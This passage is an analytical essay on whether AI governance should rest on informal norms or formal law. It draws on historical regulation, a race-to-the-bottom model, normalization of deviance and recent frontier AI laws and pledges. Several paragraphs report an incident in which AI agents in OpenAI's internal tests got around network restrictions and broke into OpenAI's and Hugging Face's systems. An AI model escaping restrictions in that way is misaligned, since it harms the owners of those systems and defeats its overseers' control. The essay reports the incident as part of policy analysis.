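The third argument is that early law turns a guess about a technology into a rule that later inventions must fit. If lawmakers can't foresee how the technology will develop, and their rules tend to outlast the machines they were written for, lawmakers should wait. The usual cautionary example is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865.

A "locomotive" on a British road at that time was typically a heavy steam engine. Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses* recounts that an 1861 Act had already limited them to 10 miles per hour, or 5 in towns, and required a crew of two. The 1865 Act lowered the limits to 4 and 2 miles per hour and required a third person to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag and warn anyone riding or driving a horse. The Independent reports that the Act followed intense lobbying by the railways and the operators of horse-drawn carriages,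 both of which stood to lose from competition on the roads.

Petrol cars appeared in the mid-1880s, and in Britain they fell under rules meant for steam engines. According to *Locomotive Acts* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Parliament changed this in 1896 by creating a class of light locomotives, weighing less than three tons, that were exempt from the earlier Acts. The new Act still capped their speed at 14 miles per hour, as Motor Sport's *Red flag* notes, and the word "locomotives" remained in its title.

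The Act restricted light vehicles for 31 years, though Parliament dropped the red flag in 1878, keeping the speed limits and the requirement that someone walk 20 yards ahead. The Independent quotes one writer as saying that the law "effectively stopped innovation in powered road transport" for more than 25 years. The Act could have slowed steam vehicles throughout, but petrol cars for only about the last ten years, because no practical one existed before then. The story is good evidence that a law can outlast the machine its drafters had in mind, but weaker evidence of how much Britain lost.

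Dickinson's more recent example is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress wrote to catch hackers. A 1996 amendment extended it to essentially any computer connected to the internet. Its ban on exceeding "authorized access" could then cover an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy. The Supreme Court did not narrow that reading until 2021, in a case about a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for private reasons.

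This example doesn't fit neatly with Dickinson's remedy, which is to prefer broad standards that courts apply case by case. The Locomotive Act was too specific, but the computer law's problems came largely from its broad wording. Dickinson could reply that the computer law was still about one technology, unlike the general law of trespass. Even so, the two cases suggest that vague rules can age badly as well as specific ones.

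### When a fine replaces a norm

Formal penalties may also destroy a norm that was already doing some good. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran at day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, and reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. When they came late, a teacher had to stay behind, but the centres charged nothing.

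Gneezy and Rustichini followed ten centres for 20 weeks. For the first four weeks they only counted late parents. In the fifth week, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under three dollars, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, lateness roughly doubled at the six centres with the fine. Those centres dropped the fine in week 17, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate until the study ended. There was no such rise at the four comparison centres.

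One explanation is that parents had felt they were imposing on a teacher's goodwill when they were late, and the fine led them to see lateness as extra childcare they were paying for. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered that parents may not have known how a centre would respond to lateness, and learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. Only the first explanation involves the loss of a norm, and the experiment doesn't show which is right.

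The result applies only partly to companies. Managers who already weigh the costs and benefits of breaking a rule feel no guilt that a fine could displace, so a fine should make them more careful. But some of their employees do feel bound by professional norms. An engineer who objects to skipping a safety test may lose the argument if managers can say they have budgeted for the fine. The ten-shekel fine was also less than 1% of the centres' monthly fee, so the experiment doesn't show what a large fine would have done. Players in Ostrom's laboratory did best when they voted for their own fines, so penalties and norms can also support each other.

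A private organisation set the day-care fine, so the warning applies equally to an industry association that charges its members small penalties. The last few weeks of the experiment may be the most worrying for a legislature, because dropping the fine did not restore the old behaviour. A government that tries a weak penalty may likewise be unable to undo its effects by repealing it.

### The law that already applies

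The fourth argument is that existing law still applies when a legislature leaves AI to norms, just as courts remained available to Ellickson's ranchers. Fraud, negligence and breach of contract are wrongs whatever tool people use to commit them. If the law against such wrongs already covers much of the harm that AI causes, and courts can apply it to unfamiliar facts, people have considerable protection even without new legislation.

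Officials have endorsed part of this argument. The Massachusetts attorney general's office said in 2024 that existing state laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security apply to AI as they would to anything else. Thierer quoted that statement to a US House committee in September 2025, according to R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*. In his 2022 essay, he also wrote that federal agencies could already investigate misleading claims and recall unsafe cars and medical products.

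One of the harder cases Dickinson works through is defamation by a chatbot. American law has never required that a person write a libel to be liable for it. In a 1983 Georgia case, for example, a phone company could be liable for a directory that misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Dickinson argues that, on the same principle, an AI company is liable for its chatbot's false accusation if it designed the chatbot defectively, or if it learns of the accusation and keeps publishing it when it could correct the error.

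Accidents that nobody can explain are harder. A self-driving car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and its engineers might never find out why. Under an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), courts can presume negligence when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen without it. In lawsuits over Toyotas that accelerated suddenly, a court let the claims proceed even though the plaintiff's expert couldn't identify a precise error in the software. Courts could also hold AI companies liable without proof of negligence, as they already do for manufacturing defects.

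When elevators were new, American courts treated the industry's usual practice as relevant, but not decisive, in judging whether a builder had taken enough care. Judge Learned Hand made the same point in 1932, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new safety devices. A court could therefore use a norm among AI developers as evidence against a company that broke it, but could also find the norm itself too lax.

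General law usually acts only after someone has been hurt, and Dickinson defends this order. Dickinson also accepts that some victims who can't prove fault will recover nothing, and recommends insurance for them. But a lawsuit needs a victim with a reason to sue and a defendant who can pay. Lawsuits work better for a car crash than for a harm spread thinly over millions of people, or one that costs more than the defendant is worth. Judges would also be making policy, using only the disputes that happen to reach them. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024) observes that rulings against the makers of generative AI shape the technology's effects on society as a whole, beyond the person who sued.

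### How to tell a good norm from a bad one

The lawyer Timothy Sandefur, who admires much of Hayek's work, set out the main philosophical objection in his Cato Unbound essay *Four Problems with Spontaneous Order*. Sandefur argues that whether an order looks designed depends on how closely one looks. An executive plans and imposes a new company policy, but in the economy as a whole that policy is one experiment among thousands. Similarly, legislators design a statute, but it also becomes one more rule in a legal system that no one designed as a whole.

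If a law is itself part of the spontaneous order, nobody can object to it merely because it interferes with that order. Sandefur compares this to evolution, which can explain lions and antelopes but can't determine whether a lion should eat a particular antelope.

A further problem is how to recognise an unjust norm. Hayek distrusted abstract ideals of justice and preferred to ask whether a rule was consistent with the rest of the system. Sandefur replies that an unjust system can become more consistent without becoming better. Judges in the American South before the Civil War often resolved contradictions in the law of slavery by declaring enslaved people a unique category, or by treating them more consistently as property.

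Sandefur also describes an architect planning the paths on a college campus. A follower of Hayek advises waiting a year to see where students walk, and paving those routes. A year later the students have changed, and the follower advises waiting another year. The story is a fair challenge to anyone who would let norms lead on AI, because unless they specify when to stop waiting, the same reasons will justify waiting again next year.

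Cato Unbound published three replies. John Hasnas answers that the distinction is real, because only a designed order has a final decision maker. By this test the EU's AI Act is designed and scientists' habit of disclosing AI help is spontaneous, which seems right. Hasnas thinks that spontaneous orders leave more room for peaceful cooperation and tend to reduce coercion gradually, but admits that they will always be "riddled with injustice". Daniel Klein argues that much of Hayek's vagueness was deliberate, meant to reach readers who would have rejected a blunter liberalism. Bruce Caldwell suggests that Hayek either judged rules by their consequences or was only describing how orders arise, without recommending them.

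Caldwell's first suggestion is the most useful for AI. It gives people a standard from outside the order, because they can judge a norm by what happens when others follow it. But it also means that norms deserve no special respect for having grown by themselves. Whether to let them lead is then a practical question, and the answer could differ between, say, student essays and weapons research.

### Perverse orders and exempt risks

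Some spontaneous orders are harmful by almost any standard. Wood and colleagues call them "perverse" emergent orders, and their examples include conspiracy networks, racist mobilisation and violent militias. Generative AI can strengthen such groups by making persuasive material cheaper to produce and helping it reach more people. These groups have norms, and their members may coordinate very well, which is part of what makes them dangerous.

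Wood and colleagues still favour soft law and private governance, which they think can restrain harmful uses without ending the experimentation that made generative AI useful. They think a federal structure supports both. But a militia is unlikely to adopt a code of conduct for using AI. Soft law would have to work mainly through the companies that supply the tools, and those companies would need a reason to turn away paying customers.

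Supporters of this position accept that some people will be harmed before the law responds, but they differ over which harms are too serious for this approach. Thierer makes the clearest exception, writing that some technologies need immediate formal regulation and perhaps prohibition, and that "existential risks" deserve more urgent attention than other concerns. Dickinson makes no comparable exception and wants restrictions to follow demonstrated harm. Chilson doubts the most extreme danger. Reason's *Neil Chilson* page lists an article titled *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. Hemphill and Longstreet also thought that no existing AI really posed an existential threat, but they were writing in 2023 about GPT-4 and similar systems.

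Thierer allows an exception, writing that precautionary restrictions are most justifiable when harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". If a harm must be probable as well as catastrophic to qualify, norms would lead on nearly everything, because nobody can yet show that an AI catastrophe is likely. If a harm only has to be catastrophic and irreversible, the exception could cover the most capable models, and Thierer's own principle would support formal rules for them before any disaster.

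## The case for setting formal rules early

People who want formal rules early start from the exception that Thierer allows. They worry mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because they think it could do harm so large or permanent that rules should not wait until it happens. Most uses of AI fall outside that category, so these advocates can agree with Hayek's followers on much and still want a statute for a handful of companies.

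*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made this case early. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. The paper gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to govern. First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning, even after release, as when users found that models solve more problems if told to reason step by step. Second, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is released. Third, models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to a model called LLaMa, and within a week people had posted it on public websites, where it could be downloaded by people who don't follow the norms of careful developers.

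Anderljung and colleagues call self-regulation an important first step but don't expect it to be enough. They want experts and the public to develop safety standards, regulators to see what happens inside the companies, and an authority to punish violations. They would require licences only if there were evidence of potential large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate.

Similar calls have since come from more powerful people. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that the limits should build on companies' voluntary pledges and enforce them. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the heads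 of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation that included independent testing.

### Harm to people outside the group

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When someone uses a model to make a fake intimate image, for example, the victim suffers harm that isn't counted in the cost of developing the model.

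Outsiders also have little say in the norm. Hayek's argument relied on people adjusting to one another, each using what they know. The person in the fake image had no part in that, and developers who want one another's respect can ignore a stranger's disapproval. Wong similarly complains in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that when industry writes its own rules, citizens may not be invited to the discussion or may have no power to influence it. Legislatures have to hear such people, which is partly why they are slow.

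Dickinson would answer that courts can make companies pay for the harm they do to outsiders. Bengio and colleagues treat whether courts can do this as an open question. Several parties may share responsibility for one injury, including the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, and the user. Much of the evidence about how a company managed its risks is also private.

The argument from outsiders is weaker for the largest dangers. An engineered pandemic would threaten developers and their families too, so developers have their own reasons to prevent one. For dangers on that scale, the case for rules depends more on the argument from competition.

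### The race model

A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have warned of a competitive "race to the bottom", although they prefer to address it through industry-led practice alongside government oversight.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) turns the worry into a small mathematical model. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

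After that, only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI works well with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 0.595 and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and they keep undercutting each other until both are at 0.5. A team that then cut to 0.4 would again raise its chance of winning to 0.595, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. So the race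 ends with a one in two chance of disaster. Each team is as likely to win as when both took full precautions, but its expected payoff has halved.

The general result comes from weighing the same gain and loss. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. The cut also makes disaster likelier by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

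s = µ / (en),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from winning unsafely, while a cut gains as much ground as before. The table shows the risk of disaster for µ = 1 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
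| 5 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

Information raises the danger because teams can match their risks to their position. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, and a close race becomes very dangerous. However, adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, two teams with no information about capability take full precautions and the risk disappears.

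In the worked case, a rule that held both teams to full precautions would double each team's expected payoff without changing its chance of winning. Each team should therefore want such a rule, as long as it also binds the other. This may help explain why laboratory leaders ask for regulation. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 leaders of the largest laboratories said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

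A norm would be a poor substitute for a formal rule inside the model, because the formula for keeping a norm relied on punishment in later rounds and the teams here race only once. Real laboratories release AI systems repeatedly and can punish one another in small ways, so the single-race model fits best if someone is close to a lead that nobody could reverse.

The model also makes the simplifying assumptions that all teams dislike each other equally and that taking precautions never helps a team finish first. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that developers may need some safety for their system to work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Armstrong and colleagues mention mergers and agreements as ways out of the race. The model therefore supports restraint that binds every competitor, which a contract or treaty might provide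 as well as a statute could.

It also suggests being careful with compulsory disclosure, since telling rivals who is ahead could make things worse. The disclosure that Rosenbacke and colleagues want from laboratories avoids this problem because it covers who has the power to stop a project and how long checking takes compared with building, but not how capable the models are.

### Companies that judge themselves

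Even a company that sincerely wants to keep a safety norm must judge its own compliance. Rost (2026) objects in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that frontier laboratories write their own commitments, define the risks, choose the tests and revise the commitments on their own authority. Rost rated several governance arrangements on six criteria, including legitimacy. The laboratories' voluntary commitments failed on four criteria and came under strain on the other two, while American regulation of medical AI came under strain on only one.

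These are one author's ratings, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reaches a compatible result by a different method. It assesses how well four political arrangements would support 20 measures for governing AI models in use. Self-regulation provides the weakest support, though it would still help with 13 of the measures. It would block three outright because they require a trusted third party, rather than the company itself, to certify what the company reports.

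Wong gives lawyers and doctors as examples of professions that judge themselves well, and social media companies as a less successful case. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, writes more bluntly in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself."

The objection shows that somebody else should do the judging, but not that it must be a government agency. An article in Lawfare proposes bodies like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers govern themselves under federal supervision. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control.

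### Early practice as the baseline for law

Legislators seldom regulate a technology from scratch. Wong warns that governments may turn an industry's own rules into law, including rules that first served corporate goals, and that this is more likely where lawmakers lack the skill to write their own. Recent American laws partly fit this pattern. California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier AI laws around transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers were writing these frameworks voluntarily before a few governments began to require them.

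If early practice becomes the legal minimum, outsiders have the best chance of influencing the rule while the practice is still forming. But this is a better argument for involving them early than for passing a statute early. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that "premature government action could risk ossification", which is also the complaint about the Locomotive Act. Since a statute can preserve the legislature's guess if it passes early and the industry's if it passes late, legislating early is better only if the legislature's guess is better, or at least easier to correct. The Collingridge dilemma is a reason to doubt that the legislature's guess would be better.

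### How standards slip without bad faith

The arguments so far assume that companies know what a safe standard is and have reasons to fall short of it. Standards can also slip while everyone believes they are being careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. A practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because people repeat it and nothing terrible happens. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) use three disasters to apply the idea to AI laboratories.

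Vaughan developed the concept from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On 27 January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching the next morning, fearing that cold would make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had recorded erosion of the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return had made the erosion look more acceptable. By that night, people who wanted to delay had to show that the launch was dangerous, when the burden should have been on those who wanted to launch to show that it was safe.

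At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and part of the reactor core melted. The operators had spent years fixing small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them. When several faults occurred at once, the instruments gave contradictory readings and nobody in the control room could tell what was happening inside the reactor.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Under pressure from a new Airbus model, Boeing had modified an old aircraft instead of designing a new one. During development, its engineers gave MCAS more control over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, and they judged each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration,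 whose managers overruled their own engineers' concerns.

Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms in these histories and argue that all four operate in AI laboratories.

| Mechanism | How it works | What they point to in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Deadlines and rivals make safety work look like delay | Competition among a few laboratories, and between the United States and China |
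| False assurance from past success | People take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety | Good test scores and uneventful releases that help to justify the next release |
| Structural secrecy | The division of labour keeps warnings from those who could act on them | Safety teams that work apart from product teams and may not influence releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Overseers come to trust the firms they oversee | Laboratories that define, run and enforce their own evaluations |

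Normalization is a kind of decay that the formula for cheating leaves out, because the formula assumes that people recognise a breach when they see one. The group's idea of a breach shifts a little at a time, so nobody feels guilty or sees anyone to punish. Organic norms are especially vulnerable because they have no original text to measure the drift against. Frontier AI also has no mature engineering standard to compare practice with.

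Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in 2026 in which AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its significance until an audit in July.

It is hard to tell from outside whether this was normalization. Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence, which includes resignations by safety researchers and repeated revisions of safety policies, would look much the same if companies were honestly learning. They suggest checking whether the revisions followed new safety findings, which would point to learning, or moves by competitors, which would point to slipping standards. They also concede that AI developers discuss their own risks far more than NASA or Boeing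 did before their disasters.

### Disasters under regulation

All three disasters happened under formal rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversaw Three Mile Island, the FAA certified the 737 MAX, and NASA was itself a government agency with a formal launch review. A supporter of letting norms lead could fairly ask what another statute would have added. Barkett and colleagues share some of this doubt. They write that because people drifted while following procedures, merely adding rules or compliance requirements is "unlikely to be sufficient".

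However, the cases can't show that regulation is useless. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and say they show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. The cases also can't show how many accidents the same industries would have had without regulators. They do weaken the argument for one kind of rule, the detailed list of steps that a company can complete while its standards slip.

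Advocates of early rules reply that independent inspection matters more than the number of rules. Barkett and colleagues find that in all three cases, people inside the organisation raised concerns and their superiors overruled them. NASA's safety engineers reported to the managers who were under pressure to launch, and the FAA had handed much of its checking to Boeing. On this reading, the disasters are further evidence against letting organisations judge themselves, and two of the organisations that failed at it were public bodies.

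Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators who don't need a developer's permission for access, don't depend on its funding and can publish what they find. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of both the FAA and the industry. The board is best known for its work after crashes, but an AI inspector would need to act before a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an outside supervisor with the authority to stop a project.

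Inspection of this kind still needs a formal rule. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, but a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily. A contract could prevent that for the companies that sign one, but only a law could bind the rest. In July 2026, members of both parties in the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI backs the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026).

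An inspector that lacks expertise will still be tempted to rely on the company's own staff, as the FAA did. People learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them, so the expertise is concentrated in the laboratories. Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating officials between roles and making them wait before they take jobs in the industry. Those measures would make inspectors more independent, but wouldn't by themselves teach them how to evaluate models.

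Few governments can inspect AI systems yet. Only 29 countries have independent oversight bodies for AI, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States and China, which produced nearly nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024 according to Bengio and colleagues, did not sign. The signatories could keep uninspected models out of their markets, but that would not have stopped the OpenAI agents, which broke out during internal training and testing.

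## The case for norms as a first stage of law

The third position treats norms and formal rules as two stages of one process. Developers and their critics work out practices for a new technology, experience shows which of them hold up, and a legislature makes those binding. The resulting law is based on tested practices, but until it takes effect, a company that breaks them faces only informal penalties. The strength of the position therefore depends on whether pledges grow into statutes or let governments avoid writing them.

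### The norm life cycle

The best-known account of how informal rules become official is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. They studied norms among states, such as women's right to vote and the ban on anti-personnel landmines, and described a three-stage life cycle.

| Stage | Who drives it | Why they act | How the norm spreads |
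|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs", with an organisation behind them | They believe in the cause | Persuasion |
| Cascade | Governments and international bodies | They want standing among their peers | Imitation and peer pressure |
| Internalisation | Lawyers, professions and officials | They take the norm for granted | Habit and routine |

A norm moves from emergence to cascade at a tipping point. For example, about 60 states, roughly a third of the world's states, supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 had signed a treaty by that December. Which states join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. A landmine ban, for instance, would achieve little if only countries without mines agreed to it. Among AI developers, the critical members are presumably the few companies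 that build frontier models.

In this account, people deliberately create norms, so most norms aren't organic in the strict sense. States often write a norm into a treaty before the cascade, so law isn't the last stage. The treaty helps the norm spread by defining what counts as a breach. Finnemore and Sikkink also stress that many norms never reach the tipping point. The life cycle describes how successful norms developed, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular AI pledge will complete it.

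### Licensed private regulators

Some supporters of the middle position would rather design the first stage than wait for it. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a scheme with seven parts:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies to set standards for AI developers. Each body must show technical and legal competence, and independence from the industry.
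2. A developer may choose to seek certification from one of these bodies, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. In return, the developer gets a "safe harbor". If someone misuses its model and injures another person, the victim can't sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful harm.
4. The commission periodically audits each private body and decides whether to renew its licence.
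5. A developer that has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent gets no protection.
6. A private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that doesn't meet its standards.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a private body that has been negligent, for example by ignoring violations.

Ball thinks lawsuits can handle many of the harms AI will cause but shouldn't set the standards for building frontier models, because judges and juries with no expertise would write the first ones. Ball compares AI with the telephone network, whose owners aren't liable when a caller commits fraud, and expects AI to become just as basic to everything else people do.

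The commission would ideally license several private bodies so they could compete and try different methods. Developers might then choose the most lenient one. Ball tries to prevent this by making developers who choose the same regulator share the consequences. Suppose companies A and B both choose lenient regulator C, and a model from B then causes a major harm. The commission can revoke C's licence, which strips A of its protection as well, so A has a reason to avoid C. The threat is weaker if C certifies most of the industry, because the commission might hesitate to expose every large laboratory to lawsuits at once.

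The safe harbor would place some of the burden on outsiders, since the victim of a misused model couldn't sue its developer, the defendant most able to pay. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the safe harbor to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. The safe harbor would never cover a model that escaped from its developer's own systems and harmed others, so it wouldn't have shielded OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

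The scheme also works only if developers fear lawsuits. If courts seldom hold developers liable for misuse, the safe harbor offers them little and they have no reason to submit to audits. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, whose idea of "regulatory markets" inspired the proposal, would require each company to choose a regulator, but Ball prefers to let the scheme compete with the existing system. As evidence about real harms builds up, lawmakers could set targets for the private regulators, such as a maximum number of injuries. This would follow the middle position on a small scale, except that a statute has to come first to create the private regulators.

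### A standards body run by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a standards body led by the United States. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' organisation that Lawfare also took as a model. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. A single body would have no lenient rival to undercut its standards. But companies would have only one institution to win over, and nobody could compare its tests with a competitor's.

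FINRA is less voluntary than the comparison may suggest. Since 1983, federal law has required most brokers who deal with the public to join such an organisation, and a federal agency approves its rules. A broker whom FINRA expels can lose the right to do business. An AI standards body could start work without a statute, but it couldn't stop a laboratory from leaving and releasing a model anyway.

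Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She listed a duty to fix the problems testers find among those tools. Hassabis's body could therefore learn to test models while it was voluntary, but a legislature would probably still have to attach consequences to the results.

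### How safety frameworks became law

The history of company safety frameworks is the strongest evidence for the middle position. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to write their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 29 September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which required the largest developers to publish a framework from January 2026.

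SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers generally must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against staff who report serious dangers.

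The European Union took a less direct route. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, describes one way to do so. Its safety chapter requires a framework much like those that companies already had. Meta refused to sign the code, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

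| | Before these laws | California's SB 53 | The EU's AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a safety framework | Voluntary | Compulsory for large developers, who must publish it | Part of the code; others must show compliance another way |
| Following it | The company's word | A legal duty | Signatories commit to it, and the AI Office can check |
| Reporting serious incidents | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory |
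| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | The company | The company | The company, though the code names four risks it must assess |
| Largest fine | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's experience suggests that the existing practice made legislation easier to pass. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers who failed to take reasonable care. The bill he signed a year later stayed closer to what leading companies already did. Two bills in one state are weak evidence, and an expert panel had also advised Newsom in between. But a legislature can probably require a practice more easily when companies already follow it, because they can't say it is impossible.

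The same closeness limits what the law achieves. SB 53 requires a developer to have a framework but lets it decide most of the content. The developer can later raise the level of danger it accepts, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. This is a milder version of what Wong feared, that governments would turn an industry's own rules into law.

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, while the EU's is $600 million. A company could treat the Californian fine as a price, much as some parents in Haifa may have treated the charge for lateness. The EU could not impose its fines on developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether they work better.

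In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the first public accusation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The watchdog argued that this rating triggered a requirement in OpenAI's own framework for safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act alone for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general, the only official who can seek fines under the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

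The accusation therefore brought no immediate ruling. The dispute was now about a possible violation of law, whereas before 2026 it would have been about a broken promise. But OpenAI had written the disputed text itself, and a company that writes the rule it must follow can leave it vague.

Practice can also become law without anyone choosing it. The EU expected independent bodies to write technical standards under its AI Act for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but the bodies missed their deadline of August 2025. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies are meanwhile deciding for themselves what the Act's general terms require, and that courts may later treat the companies' paperwork as defining what the law means. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud using a risk-scoring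 algorithm. No published standard set an acceptable error rate, so nothing outside the agency forced it to stop. The middle position depends on people testing a practice before it becomes law, which nobody has done here.

### The White House accord

The main evidence against the middle position is that a pledge can take the place of the law it was meant to prepare. On 29 September 2026, a year to the day after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

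1. Each company has internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
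4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved in it.

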